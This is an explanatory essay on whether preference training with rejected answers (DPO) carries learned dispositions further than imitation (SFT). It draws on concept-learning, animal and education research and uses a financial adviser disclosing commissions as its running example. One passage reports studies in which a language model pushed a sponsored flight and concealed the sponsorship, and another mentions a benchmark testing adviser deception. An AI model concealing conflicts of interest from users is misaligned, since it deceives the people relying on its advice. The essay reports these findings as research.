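# Do Contrastive Negative Examples Make Learned Dispositions Generalize Further than Imitation?

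## Two ways to train a disposition, and what it means for it to transfer

A language model can learn a disposition, such as honesty or caution, from example answers. In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every example is a good answer, and training makes the model more likely to write similar text. In pairwise training, each good answer comes with a worse answer to the same question, called the rejected answer, and training makes the good answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected answer is the contrastive negative example.

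In some experiments from 2025 and 2026, pairwise training carried a behaviour over to new types of task, while imitation of the same good answers did not. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers interfered with a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. After pairwise training on 5,000 pairs, the model reported interference more often when there was some than when there was none, by 14.4 percentage points. After imitation of the good answers from such pairs, it reported interference less often when there was some than when there was none, by 13.5 points. Other results go the opposite way. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found that imitation matched or beat pairwise methods in code completion when the data was carefully chosen. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues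 (2026) trained models to avoid risk in small gambles and then offered them astronomically large ones. The models chose the safe option about 70% of the time after imitation and 52% after pairwise training.

### How the two kinds of training work

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability that the model writes that answer. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable values. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) describes fine-tuning as continuing the training on a smaller, more specific data set. At each training step, the software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the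 current examples, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

For imitation the loss is

−log π(y⁺ | x)

where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the good answer, π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to write y⁺ and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Because the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, every piece of the answer counts: the words that carry the disposition, and also the greeting and the punctuation.

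Bad answers do not appear in this formula. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, raising the probability of y⁺ must lower the probability of some other answers, but the loss does not specify which. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) points out that training may even raise the probability of a similar bad answer along with the good one.

The commonest pairwise method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

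−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here y⁻ is the rejected answer. π_ref is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, usually taken after a round of SFT. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. OpenAI accepts values between 0 and 2 and describes the high ones as conservative.

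Before the first training step the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log ½, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.63. The loss would drop by the same amount if the good answer's probability didn't change and the rejected answer's fell to a quarter of its original value, because the loss depends only on the difference between the logs of the two fractions.

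The formula comes from the older Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r is a hidden quality score. Rafailov and colleagues showed that β log(π/π_ref) can replace r, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the subtraction, so DPO does not need a separate scoring model.

Other methods use a reward model, a network that scores answers. Developers train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers so that it scores the preferred one higher. The language model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) favours those that score well over those that score badly, so the model's own failures serve as negative examples.

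### Dispositions, and how far they can travel

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* illustrates the need for consistency across situations with someone who is truthful among friends but regularly deceives parents and teachers. Few people would call that person honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives a stricter account, in which honesty includes what a person notices, values and feels as well as what she does. On this account, it would be reckless to call someone honest after one honest action or even a series of similar ones.

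Experiments on language models mostly test behaviour, so they have to rely on the thinner definition. The warning about similar actions still applies, since a thousand test questions in the format of the training data are a series of similar actions. Asking the model about itself is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour, because the dispositions it claims in a questionnaire may not carry over to what it does, according to *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026). *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) goes further and attributes most of a model's apparent profile to the way it is measured.

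A financial adviser is a convenient example. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), brokers must tell retail customers in writing about material conflicts of interest, including how they are paid, before or at the time of a recommendation. Language models in comparable positions do not always do so. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the older OpenAI model gpt-3.5-turbo brought up a sponsored flight in 11 of 100 trials where the user had asked to book a different one, and it concealed the sponsorship in 55% of those cases. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tests for deception with an adviser on commission, where the product that pays the adviser most has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility.

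Suppose, then, that a bank trains a model to disclose its commission, using customers' questions about retirement funds. The good answer recommends a fund and adds that the bank earns 1% on the sale. The rejected answer, in pairwise training, makes the same recommendation and leaves the commission out. After training, the model may meet situations like these:

| What changes | The adviser's new situation |
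|---|---|
| Wording | The customer asks "Where would you put my savings?" instead of "Which retirement fund should I buy?" |
| Topic | The customer wants a mortgage or life insurance. |
| Answer format | The model fills in a form with fixed fields, none of them meant for commissions. |
| Type of task | Nobody asks for advice. The model buys and sells for a client through software commands, or drafts a market newsletter. |
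| Stakes | A pension fund is placing $2 billion, and disclosure may cost the bank the contract. |

Near transfer means using what one has learned in situations much like the training, such as when the wording or topic changes. Far transfer means using it on a new type of task, and a new format falls somewhere between the two. The terms come from education research. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) uses "near" for transfer between highly similar school tasks and "far" for transfer from school subjects to settings outside school.

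The order of the rungs is partly a convention. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of studies on people, separates nine dimensions of transfer and attributes the unresolved debate over far transfer to comparisons of "apples and oranges". Stakes, for example, are a separate dimension because they can rise while the wording and format stay the same. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues varied the stakes across 98 orders of magnitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) worked on the same disposition but changed the form of the decision. They embedded it in a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, or replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely".

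A single average over all these tests can hide important differences between learning methods. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on programming problems at five levels of increasing distance from the original: the original problem, the same problem in another programming language, the same problem with a new story, a different problem of the same family, and an unrelated problem. The ranking of the methods changed across these levels. A claim that one method "generalizes better" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level.

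### Two meanings of "generalizes further"

Even on a single rung, "generalize further" can mean either that the behaviour appears in more places (spread) or that it appears where it is called for and not elsewhere (discrimination). The difference is familiar in the case of honesty, since a person can be honest without being tactless or indiscreet, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The adviser should disclose a real commission but not invent one for a savings account that pays none.

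Imagine two versions of the adviser in new situations. Version A discloses a commission in 95% of the cases where there is one, but also claims to receive a commission in 80% of the cases where there is none. For version B, the figures are 70% and 2%. Version A has the greater spread, but the customer learns almost nothing from its statements. Youden's J, a standard measure of discrimination, is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. It is 15 points for A and 68 for B. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) scores transfer this way for models that learn to decline unanswerable forecasting questions.

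The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In the introspection tests of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Google's Gemma3-27B, which had no fine-tuning, reported interference in about 40% of the trials that contained it and 42.3% of those that did not, so it could not tell them apart. The chat version detected only 10.8% at one strength of interference, but it had no false alarms. Counting only correct detections would have favored the base model.

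Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Metis-SPECS*, use a different yardstick, a "generalization factor" that combines the gain on the trained answer format with the gain on other formats:

5 · G_trained · G_other / (4 · G_trained + G_other)

A method that gains 20 points on the trained format and 5 elsewhere scores 5.9, while one that gains 10 on each scores 10, so the formula favors balanced gains. It can also penalize misplaced behaviour, but only if the tests used to measure those gains include situations where the behaviour would be wrong.

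A negative example can help with one of these goals and hurt the other. If every rejected answer leaves out a commission, the training favours disclosure, and the model can lower its loss by adding a stock sentence about commissions to everything it writes. Rejected answers that mention a non-existent commission should reduce false alarms, but they may also make the model fail to disclose a real commission that is hard to spot in an unfamiliar case. Imitation can also teach the model when to mention a commission and when not to, if some of the good answers are about commission-free products and mention no commission. It can't do this in an experiment where every good answer discloses a commission.

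Risk aversion is two-sided in the same way. Dhoot and colleagues want a model that takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. A model that always takes the sure thing applies caution too broadly, and they test for this separately. *Selective Generalization* deals with a more serious form of the problem, in which a trained behaviour becomes harmful because the model extends it too far.

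### What a fair comparison holds equal

An experimenter can credit the rejected answer with a difference in transfer only after ruling out the other differences between the two methods, starting with the good answers each one learns from. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice that loses sight of what the user is trying to achieve, compares released stages of one model, OLMo-2. The model showed one fault in 52.3% of cases both before and after SFT, and in 13.8% after DPO. That drop can't be credited to pairwise training alone, because the model learned from different data at each stage and had already been through SFT when DPO began. OpenAI recommends the same order to its customers, so finished models are a poor place to look for the effect of the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues kept the good answers the same by using the preferred answer from each pair for imitation.

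Equal amounts of data are hard to define. A thousand pairs contain a thousand good answers but two thousand answers in all, so experimenters can match the number of good answers or the total amount of text, but rarely both. Training length also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance outside the trained domain may dip before it recovers, so a short run can make imitation look worse than it is. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compare methods at points where each has learned the training problems equally well, which removes any advantage a method might have from simply learning more.

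A less obvious difference is the reference model. DPO uses π_ref to keep the new model close to the old one, and plain SFT has no such constraint, so pairwise training might transfer better only because it does less damage to what the model could already do. To test this, experimenters can add a penalty to SFT for drifting away from the starting model, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, or they can remove π_ref from the pairwise loss. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports both checks, and pairwise training kept its advantage in each. Some papers, such as *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), print the DPO loss without the reference model, so readers can't tell from the name "DPO" alone whether training used one.

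The source of the answers also matters. When the developers of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) continued SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, scores fell on every task. When they instead used DPO to train the model to prefer the same answers over those of the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, scores in mathematics and coding rose strongly. They suspect that their model had little to gain from copying the preferred answers because these were weaker than the data it had already learned from. Imitation might have worked better with stronger answers or with on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) treats the source of the SFT answers as a separate variable from their number.

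*Objective Matters* (2026) comes close to the ideal design by comparing six training objectives, including SFT and DPO, with the data, domain, model architecture and optimization held fixed. But the choice of test can still favour one method. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports 58.3% for SFT and 91.7% for DPO on one of its two test sets, after training on the same legal corpus with the same budget. The test checks whether the model gives the good answer a higher probability than the bad one, which is close to what DPO directly trains it to do. To learn whether the bank's adviser discloses its commission, an experimenter has to have the adviser write the letter and check whether the disclosure is there.

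## What negative examples add to concept learning: experiments and theory, 1950s to 1980s

In a typical concept-learning experiment of the 1950s, a psychologist thinks of a rule, such as "red circles", and shows a person cards that fit it (positive instances) and cards that do not (negative instances). The person has to work out the rule. Smoke (1933) had earlier found that negative instances did not make people learn faster but did make them more accurate, especially with difficult concepts, because they jumped to wrong conclusions less often. *The Effect of Varying Proportions of Positive and Negative Instances* (Curley, 1980) reviews this work and the decades of research that followed, most of which favoured positive instances alone.

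### Equal numbers of examples, unequal information

A negative example usually carries less information than a positive one. *A Study of Thinking* (Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, 1956) used 81 cards that varied in four attributes: the number of figures (one, two or three), their shape (square, circle or cross), their color (green, red or black) and the number of borders (one, two or three). A conjunctive rule, such as "red circles" or "two borders", requires a particular value on one or more of these attributes, and there are 255 such rules. Each card fits 15 of them, so one positive card rules out the other 240, while one negative card rules out only those 15.

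Hovland and Weiss (1953) therefore compared positive and negative instances that carried equal information. They chose the series so that the positives alone, or the negatives alone, were enough to identify the rule. People could learn from negatives alone, which contradicted the view that negatives were useless. But more people succeeded with positives alone, and mixed series fell in between. Part of the difficulty with negatives was lack of practice. When Freibergs and Tulving (1961) gave people 20 problems, those who saw only negatives did far worse at first than those who saw only positives, but had almost caught up by the end.

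Bruner and his colleagues also studied people's strategies. In one, the learner takes every feature of the first positive card as the rule and drops any feature that a later positive card lacks. A learner who strictly follows this strategy gains nothing from negative cards, because the current guess is always the narrowest possible and no negative card can fit it. In another, which they called conservative focusing, the learner picks the cards. Starting from a positive card with three red circles and two borders, she might pick three green circles with two borders. If the experimenter says this card does not fit, colour must matter.

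Negative information can also be feedback on the learner's own answers. *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* (1970) compared college students who heard "right" after correct responses and nothing after errors with students who heard "wrong" after errors and nothing after correct responses. The students who heard only "wrong" did significantly better, even when the frequency of the two kinds of feedback was controlled.

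By the 1970s, researchers were separately measuring overgeneralization, which is accepting a case that doesn't belong to the concept, and undergeneralization, which is rejecting one that does. Curley describes a 1972 experiment in which Swanson taught sixth graders the ideas of population, habitat and community without defining them. The pupils who saw negative instances made fewer errors of both kinds. This advantage disappeared when Swanson repeated the experiment with definitions. Shumway found that mathematics students who saw roughly equal numbers of positive and negative instances overgeneralized less than those who saw only positive ones.

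Feldman's experiments on geometric symmetry gave less support for using negative examples. Pupils who saw just two positive instances of each concept overgeneralized less than an untrained control group, and so did pupils who saw a systematic mixture of positive and negative instances. Curley concludes from this and related work that a mixture is preferable when the learner has no definition of the concept, and that the type of instance matters less when the learner has one.

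### What pigeons learned from silence

Animal experiments show more directly how a negative example changes responses to something new. Jenkins and Harrison (1960) gave pigeons food for pecking a key while a 1,000 Hz tone sounded. The tone was always on for some birds, while others also had periods of silence in which pecking brought no food. The experimenters then played tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz. Birds in the first group pecked at much the same rate whatever the tone. *Searching for nothing* recounts that birds that had experienced the silence pecked fastest near 1,000 Hz and more slowly the further a tone was from it.

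The silence gave the birds no information about frequency, since every tone differs from silence, yet it made them sensitive to frequency. A likely explanation is that a bird has no reason to attend to a tone that is as constant as the light and walls of the box, but starts listening to it once food depends on whether it is on.

*Generalization Gradients of Inhibition Following Auditory Discrimination Learning* (Jenkins and Harrison, 1962) reports follow-up experiments with the arrangement reversed, so that the tone signalled no food and either white noise or silence signalled food. The birds then pecked somewhat less at tones close to the unrewarded one, but the effect was weak and spread over a wide range of frequencies. The researchers also trained birds to distinguish two neighbouring tones and found that pecking became concentrated around the rewarded tone. Subtracting any plausible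 curve of inhibition from the original curve of responding could not reproduce this concentration, so the negative example must do more than suppress responses to itself and nearby tones.

A more recent experiment, *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning*, also found that generalization narrowed. The mice learned to close their eyes at one tone, while a lower tone was not reinforced. Their responses to lower tones decreased whatever the distance between the two training tones. Responses fell off more steeply on that side when the training tones were further apart, so a closer negative did not produce a sharper boundary.

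Negative examples can also push behaviour too far. Hanson (1959) rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres and gave no reward at a longer wavelength. When tested, the birds pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550, on the side away from the negative, even though they had never been rewarded there. This shift, called peak shift, was larger when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to the rewarded one.

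### A rule that carried over from shapes to colours

In these tests, narrowing means that the animal responds to fewer new stimuli. Narrowing can still help transfer if the animal becomes selective about the feature that matters and ignores the others. An experiment on the concepts "same" and "different" comes closest to testing this. In matching-to-sample, a pigeon sees a sample on the middle key and gets food for pecking whichever side key shows the same thing. In the oddity task, the key that differs is correct. A bird can succeed at either task by memorizing each display, but that doesn't help it with new stimuli. Cumming and Berryman (1961) had trained pigeons to match red, green and blue, and accuracy fell to chance when the sample was yellow.

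Zentall and Hogan (1978), in *Same/different concept learning in the pigeon*, trained birds on either matching or oddity with a circle and a plus sign. Half of the birds in each group also had trials with no correct answer. On these trials, neither side key matched the sample for the matching birds, and both did for the oddity birds. All the birds then moved to red and green, with some keeping their task and others switching to the other one.

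If a bird trained with shapes has learned the relation between the keys, it should do better with colours when it keeps the same task than when it switches. Birds that kept their task did perform significantly better than birds that switched, but only if they had experienced the negative instances. A plausible reason is that a bird facing a circle and two plus signs can't rely on the habit of pecking one of the side keys and has to compare the side keys with the sample.

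*Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* objects to a similar shapes-to-colours experiment because pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway, so quick learning in the new task doesn't prove that they applied a concept. This is a good objection to evidence from speed alone, but it is weaker against a comparison between birds that kept their task and birds that switched, because both groups faced the same easy colours.

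Zentall and Hogan's next result is more open to other explanations. They trained all the birds on red and green with negative instances, moved them to yellow and blue, and saw dramatic transfer effects. But according to the same critical review, pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, which could explain some of the transfer. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that fear of anything new also disrupts accuracy at the start of such tests. Zentall and Hogan tried to reduce this fear by showing the birds yellow and blue beforehand, but it made little difference.

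### What positive examples alone cannot settle

Gold (1967) studied mathematically which concepts a learner can identify from positive examples alone, given unlimited time. His concepts were languages, each treated as a set of sentences. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the definitions and the proof in plain terms. In Gold's setup, a teacher picks one language from a known collection and presents its sentences in any order, with repeats allowed, as long as every sentence appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct. To learn the collection, it must succeed for every language in it and every permitted order.

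Sets of numbers make the proof easier to follow. Let L₁ contain only the number 1, let L₂ contain 1 and 2, let L₃ contain 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Add one more set, L∞, which contains every positive whole number. No learner can learn this collection from positive examples:

1. The teacher repeats the number 1 until the learner guesses L₁. The learner must do so eventually, because an endless series of 1s is a permitted presentation of L₁.
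2. The teacher adds the number 2 and keeps presenting 1s and 2s until the learner guesses L₂, which it must also do eventually.
3. The teacher continues in the same way with 3, 4 and every later number.

The resulting series contains every number, so it is a permitted presentation of L∞. But the learner changes its guess infinitely many times and never settles on L∞. A learner that avoids this by sticking to some guess will fail on one of the smaller sets.

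Negative examples remove the problem. Suppose the teacher goes through all the numbers in any order and says whether each belongs to the set. The learner can guess L∞ until the teacher rejects a number, and after that guess the set that ends just below the smallest number rejected so far. If the set is L₃, the teacher eventually rejects 4, and the guess is right from then on. If the set is L∞, the teacher never rejects a number, so the guess is right from the start.

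A positive example can show that a guess is too narrow, but never that it is too broad. The adviser from the previous section might learn to disclose commissions on retirement funds, on all investments, or on all financial products, or it might learn to mention a commission in every answer. Each policy covers everything the previous one covers. If every training example contains a proper disclosure, no example conflicts with the broadest policy.

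Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a collection overlap, not from the complexity of any single language. A learner that always guesses English "learns" English, and even an infinite collection is learnable if no two of its languages share a sentence. Giving the learner a better memory or a preference for certain guesses doesn't help, because the proof covers every learner. Restricting the collection of possible languages does help, so many cognitive scientists have taken the theorem as support for the view that children are born with such restrictions.

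A learner can in principle identify any rule in a finite collection from positive examples alone. It can always guess a narrowest rule that fits every example so far, as Bruner's card sorters did, and broaden the guess when a new positive example doesn't fit. The practical questions are how many examples it needs and how it behaves before it has seen enough.

### Near misses and version spaces

Winston (1970) wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of line drawings of toy blocks. In the simplest arch, two upright bricks support a third. The program stored this description and revised it with further examples. When the teacher presented the same three bricks with the uprights touching and labelled them "not an arch", the program recorded that the uprights must not touch. From another negative example, in which the third brick lay on the ground, the program recorded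 that the uprights must support that brick. A positive example, an arch with a wedge on top, broadened the description of the top piece.

Winston called the negative examples near misses. Ideally, each one differed from an arch in a single important respect, so the program could identify which difference made it a non-arch. A pile of rubble would have differed in dozens of ways, and the program could not have identified which ones mattered. Education researchers later used contrasting cases to test a related idea with students.

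We can use the adviser to count what each kind of example contributes. Every situation has three yes/no attributes: whether the bank earns a commission, whether the customer is asking about a retirement fund (otherwise a mortgage), and whether the answer is a letter (otherwise a form). The correct rule is to disclose whenever there is a commission, but the learner doesn't know that.

The first positive example is a disclosure in a letter about a retirement fund that pays a commission. Each of its three attributes (letter, retirement fund, commission) may be necessary for disclosure or irrelevant to it, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conjunctive rules remain, from "disclose always" to "disclose only if all three attributes are present". A near miss, such as a retirement letter with no commission, where disclosure is wrong, eliminates the four rules that don't require a commission and leaves 4 of the 8.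 A commission-free mortgage form, which differs from the first example in all three attributes, eliminates only "disclose always" and leaves 7. A second positive example that differs in one attribute, such as a retirement form with a commission, shows that the letter format is unnecessary and also leaves 4.

The number of remaining rules does not show what the learner would do next, so the last two columns of the table give its probability of disclosing in two cases, assuming it treats those rules as equally likely. One case is a mortgage form with a commission, where disclosure is right, and the other is a retirement letter without a commission, where disclosure is wrong.

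| Examples so far | Rules left | Mortgage form, commission | Retirement letter, no commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 8 | 25% | 50% |
| One positive and a near miss | 4 | 25% | 0% |
| One positive and a negative that differs in all three attributes | 7 | 14% | 43% |
| Two positives that differ in one attribute | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Two positives and a near miss | 2 | 50% | 0% |

The near miss and the second positive each halve the number of rules, so they carry equal information in Hovland and Weiss's sense. But the second positive doubles the probability of disclosure in the distant case and does not affect the false alarm, while the near miss eliminates the false alarm and leaves the distant case at 25%. The negative that differs in everything makes correct disclosure on the mortgage form less likely, because it removes one of the two rules that would have produced it.

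The effect of a near miss on transfer also depends on which rules the learner prefers. A learner that prefers the broadest remaining rule would disclose in every answer after one positive example. After the near miss, its broadest remaining rule is "disclose if there is a commission", which carries over correctly to mortgages and forms. After the dissimilar negative, three rules are equally broad, based on the commission, the retirement fund and the letter, and the learner has no reason to choose the right one. A learner that prefers the narrowest rule gains nothing from either negative. It will disclose only in retirement letters until further positive examples broaden its rule.

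Mitchell developed a general method for this kind of elimination in the late 1970s. It uses what he called the version space, the set of all rules that fit the examples so far. A program can store only the narrowest and broadest of these rules, because they determine the rest. Positive examples broaden the narrowest rules, and negative examples narrow the broadest ones. Once the narrowest and broadest rules are the same, only that rule remains and the program can stop. With positive examples alone, the narrowest rule may already be correct, but the program can't rule out the broader ones.

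Mitchell's method learns efficiently from near misses but doesn't need them. The program can use any negative, in any order, and combine the information from several dissimilar ones. For conjunctive rules, the most informative negative is the one closest to a known positive, and the most informative positive is the one furthest from it. If a second example differs from the first positive in two of the three attributes, 2 rules remain if it is positive and 6 if it is negative.

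The method relies on the strong assumptions that the program can express the correct rule and that every label is right. If someone mislabels one proper disclosure as a mistake, the basic version of the method permanently discards the correct rule.

### Inferring negatives from their absence

A learner can sometimes do without negative examples by noticing what is missing from the positive ones. Suppose someone is thinking of a set of numbers between 1 and 100 and gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples. Most people would think of powers of two, although the even numbers fit just as well. Four numbers picked at random from the even numbers would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

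Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, explain this inference with what they call the size principle. If the examples are independent random draws from the concept, the probability of drawing n particular examples under a hypothesis h is

p(examples | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

where |h| is the number of cases that the hypothesis covers. The probability is 0 if any example falls outside h. Six numbers between 2 and 100 are powers of two and 50 are even. Four examples therefore favour "powers of two" by a factor of (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. Bayes' rule multiplies this factor by the learner's initial preference for one hypothesis over the other.

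The adviser can learn about commissions in the same way. Suppose that it sees n proper disclosures, all with a commission, and that they cover both products and both formats. Two rules remain: "disclose if there is a commission", which covers four of the eight possible situations, and "disclose always", which covers all eight. If the learner initially finds the two equally likely, the probability of the correct rule is

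2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1)

This is 89% after three examples and 99.9% after ten, by which point the learner has almost ruled out false alarms without seeing any negative examples.

This does not contradict Gold's theorem, which requires the learner to succeed for every order of presentation, including one designed to mislead it. Random sampling practically rules out such orders. Horning (1969) had already shown that a learner can identify certain probabilistic grammars from randomly sampled positive examples alone.

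The inference holds only if the examples were drawn at random from all the situations in which disclosure is right. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this strong sampling. In weak sampling, someone chooses the situations for another reason and then adds the correct behaviour, so the absence of commission-free cases leaves both rules as likely as before. A learner that wrongly assumes strong sampling can draw a false conclusion. If the bank took all ten examples from its archive of retirement letters, for instance, the same calculation would make the learner 99.9% sure that disclosure belongs only in letters, and equally sure that it belongs only in answers about retirement funds.

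Imitation training of a language model uses this kind of inference for answers, because giving probability to answers that never appear in the data raises the loss. The loss takes the prompts as given, so the model learns nothing from the fact that none of them involve commission-free products.

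## Contrasting cases and far transfer in students, 1989 to 2013

In education research, contrasting cases are examples that share their irrelevant features and differ in an important one. The idea comes from the study of perception. People who taste two wines side by side notice differences they would miss if they drank them a week apart. In the 1950s the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson argued that people learn to perceive such features by encountering examples in which those features vary systematically.

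Eleanor Gibson later described an experiment by Dibble in which adults prepared to learn the names of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. One group spent 12 minutes copying the letters, and another spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other. The copying group then learned the names no faster than people who had never seen the letters, while the contrasting group learned them significantly faster.

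In 1989 John Bransford and his colleagues applied this idea to teaching. They argued that students get little from being told a principle if they have never met the problems it solves. In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) give the example of a sentence about a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors. Anyone can understand and repeat it, but someone who has compared dressmaker's shears with barber's and nail scissors also knows that the blades of the shears are off-centre so that one can rest on the table, and could pick out the right pair in a shop.

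### Analysing data before a lecture

Schwartz and Bransford tested this on psychology students. In their first experiment, 24 undergraduates studied eight findings about memory, and the contrasting cases were small sets of data from simplified versions of classic experiments. In one set, six people list what happens when they visit the doctor. Five mention reading a magazine and one mentions following the nurse. In another, people recall a story about a patient and forget most of the unusual details, but remember that he had forgotten his wallet.

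Each student analysed the data for four of the findings and graphed the patterns. For the other four, they read about the same kind of experiments with the patterns already pointed out. Everyone then heard one lecture on all eight findings. A week later, 21 of the students predicted the results of a new experiment, in which people would read a vague passage about washing clothes, with or without its title, and then write down what they remembered. The students mostly based their predictions on the findings whose data they had analysed. They still scored 93% on average on true-or-false questions, and did well even on the findings they had only read about.

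Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) calculated in *Learning Through Case Comparisons* that analysing had an advantage over reading of d = 1.71. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

The second experiment compared analysing cases with writing a summary, a common school assignment. Eighteen graduate students analysed the cases for one topic and then read a chapter about it. For the other topic, they read the chapter and summarised it. The two assignments took about the same time, and the students wrote down about the same number of concepts in each. They still made more correct predictions on the topic whose cases they had analysed (d = 1.77). A student who missed a concept when analysing the cases still used it in a prediction with a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.11 for a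 concept missed in a summary.

In a third experiment, students who analysed the cases twice without hearing a lecture made less accurate predictions than students who analysed them once and then heard the lecture.

John Sweller, a psychologist who favours explicit instruction, objected that studies of this kind changed several things at once. The students who did better had worked with specially designed cases and received the explanation afterwards, so either could have caused the difference.

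### Inventing a formula before hearing it

In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) answered this objection by giving every student the same cases. In their first experiment, 128 eighth graders learned about density and speed. One worksheet shows three companies that transport clowns, each with two buses. One company puts nine clowns in a three-compartment bus and three clowns in a one-compartment bus, so it always packs three clowns per compartment. The other two companies pack one and two clowns per compartment.

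Half of the students read an explanation of density, with its formula and a worked example, and then calculated the density for each company. The other half were told nothing about density and had to invent a "crowdedness index", a single number for each company, using one method for all three. Both groups then completed three more worksheets the same way, on popcorn machines, the purity of gold and racing cars. The students who invented formulas heard the standard explanation only at the end.

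The researchers tested transfer with problems on other physical quantities that are also ratios. In the main one, students saw people standing on trampolines and had to determine how stiff each mat was, which depends on the number of people divided by how far the mat sinks. The first group of students met this problem in a biology test three weeks after the lessons. A second experiment with 120 students at the same school gave nearly the same results:

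| Average score | Experiment 1, invented first | Experiment 1, told first | Experiment 2, invented first | Experiment 2, told first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios in the clown worksheet, redrawn from memory a day later | 75.5% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Surface details of the worksheet, redrawn from memory | 27.1% | 31.3% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| Word problems on density and speed | 70.1% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 66.4% |
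| Transfer to surface pressure | 35.2% | 13.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Transfer to the trampolines | 53.5% | 23.0% | 50.9% | 23.3% |

Both groups could use the formulas equally well, so the students who heard the explanation first had learned what they were taught. Before doing the other three worksheets, they had also heard a lecture on the importance of ratios in physics that pointed out the ratios in the clown worksheet. But they were much less likely than the students who invented first to see a ratio in a situation they hadn't been taught about. In the second experiment, weaker students who invented first scored 40.9% on the trampoline task, compared with 32.9% for stronger students who were told first.

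Video recordings suggest why. While working on the clowns, pairs of students who had to invent an index switched their attention between companies 20 times on average. Pairs who already had the formula switched six times, since they could deal with each company separately. As a result, they made slightly fewer mistakes on the worksheets but missed what the companies had in common.

To test whether the students who invented first had only picked up the habit of looking across several examples, Schwartz and colleagues gave half of the students in the second experiment one trampoline instead of four. The advantage of inventing first was about as large with one trampoline as with four.

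Both groups had contrasting cases, so the experiment shows that these are not enough to produce this kind of transfer. Schwartz and colleagues assume that they are necessary, which the experiment doesn't show, and suggest testing this with a worksheet on which all companies pack their clowns equally tightly. The groups also differed in more than the order of instruction, because the "telling first" group practised a formula while the "inventing first" group searched for one.

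The companies on the worksheet pack their clowns at different densities, and each case is a correct example of density. A contrasting case in this sense therefore differs from a rejected answer, and from the examples of bad behaviour that some workplace trainers show to employees.

### Comparing two cases that are alike

Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson explain transfer by similarity. On their account, a learner who compares two cases matches up the parts that play the same role in each. The learner pays less attention to the features that don't match, such as the setting and the characters, and is left with a general pattern (a schema) that can be applied elsewhere.

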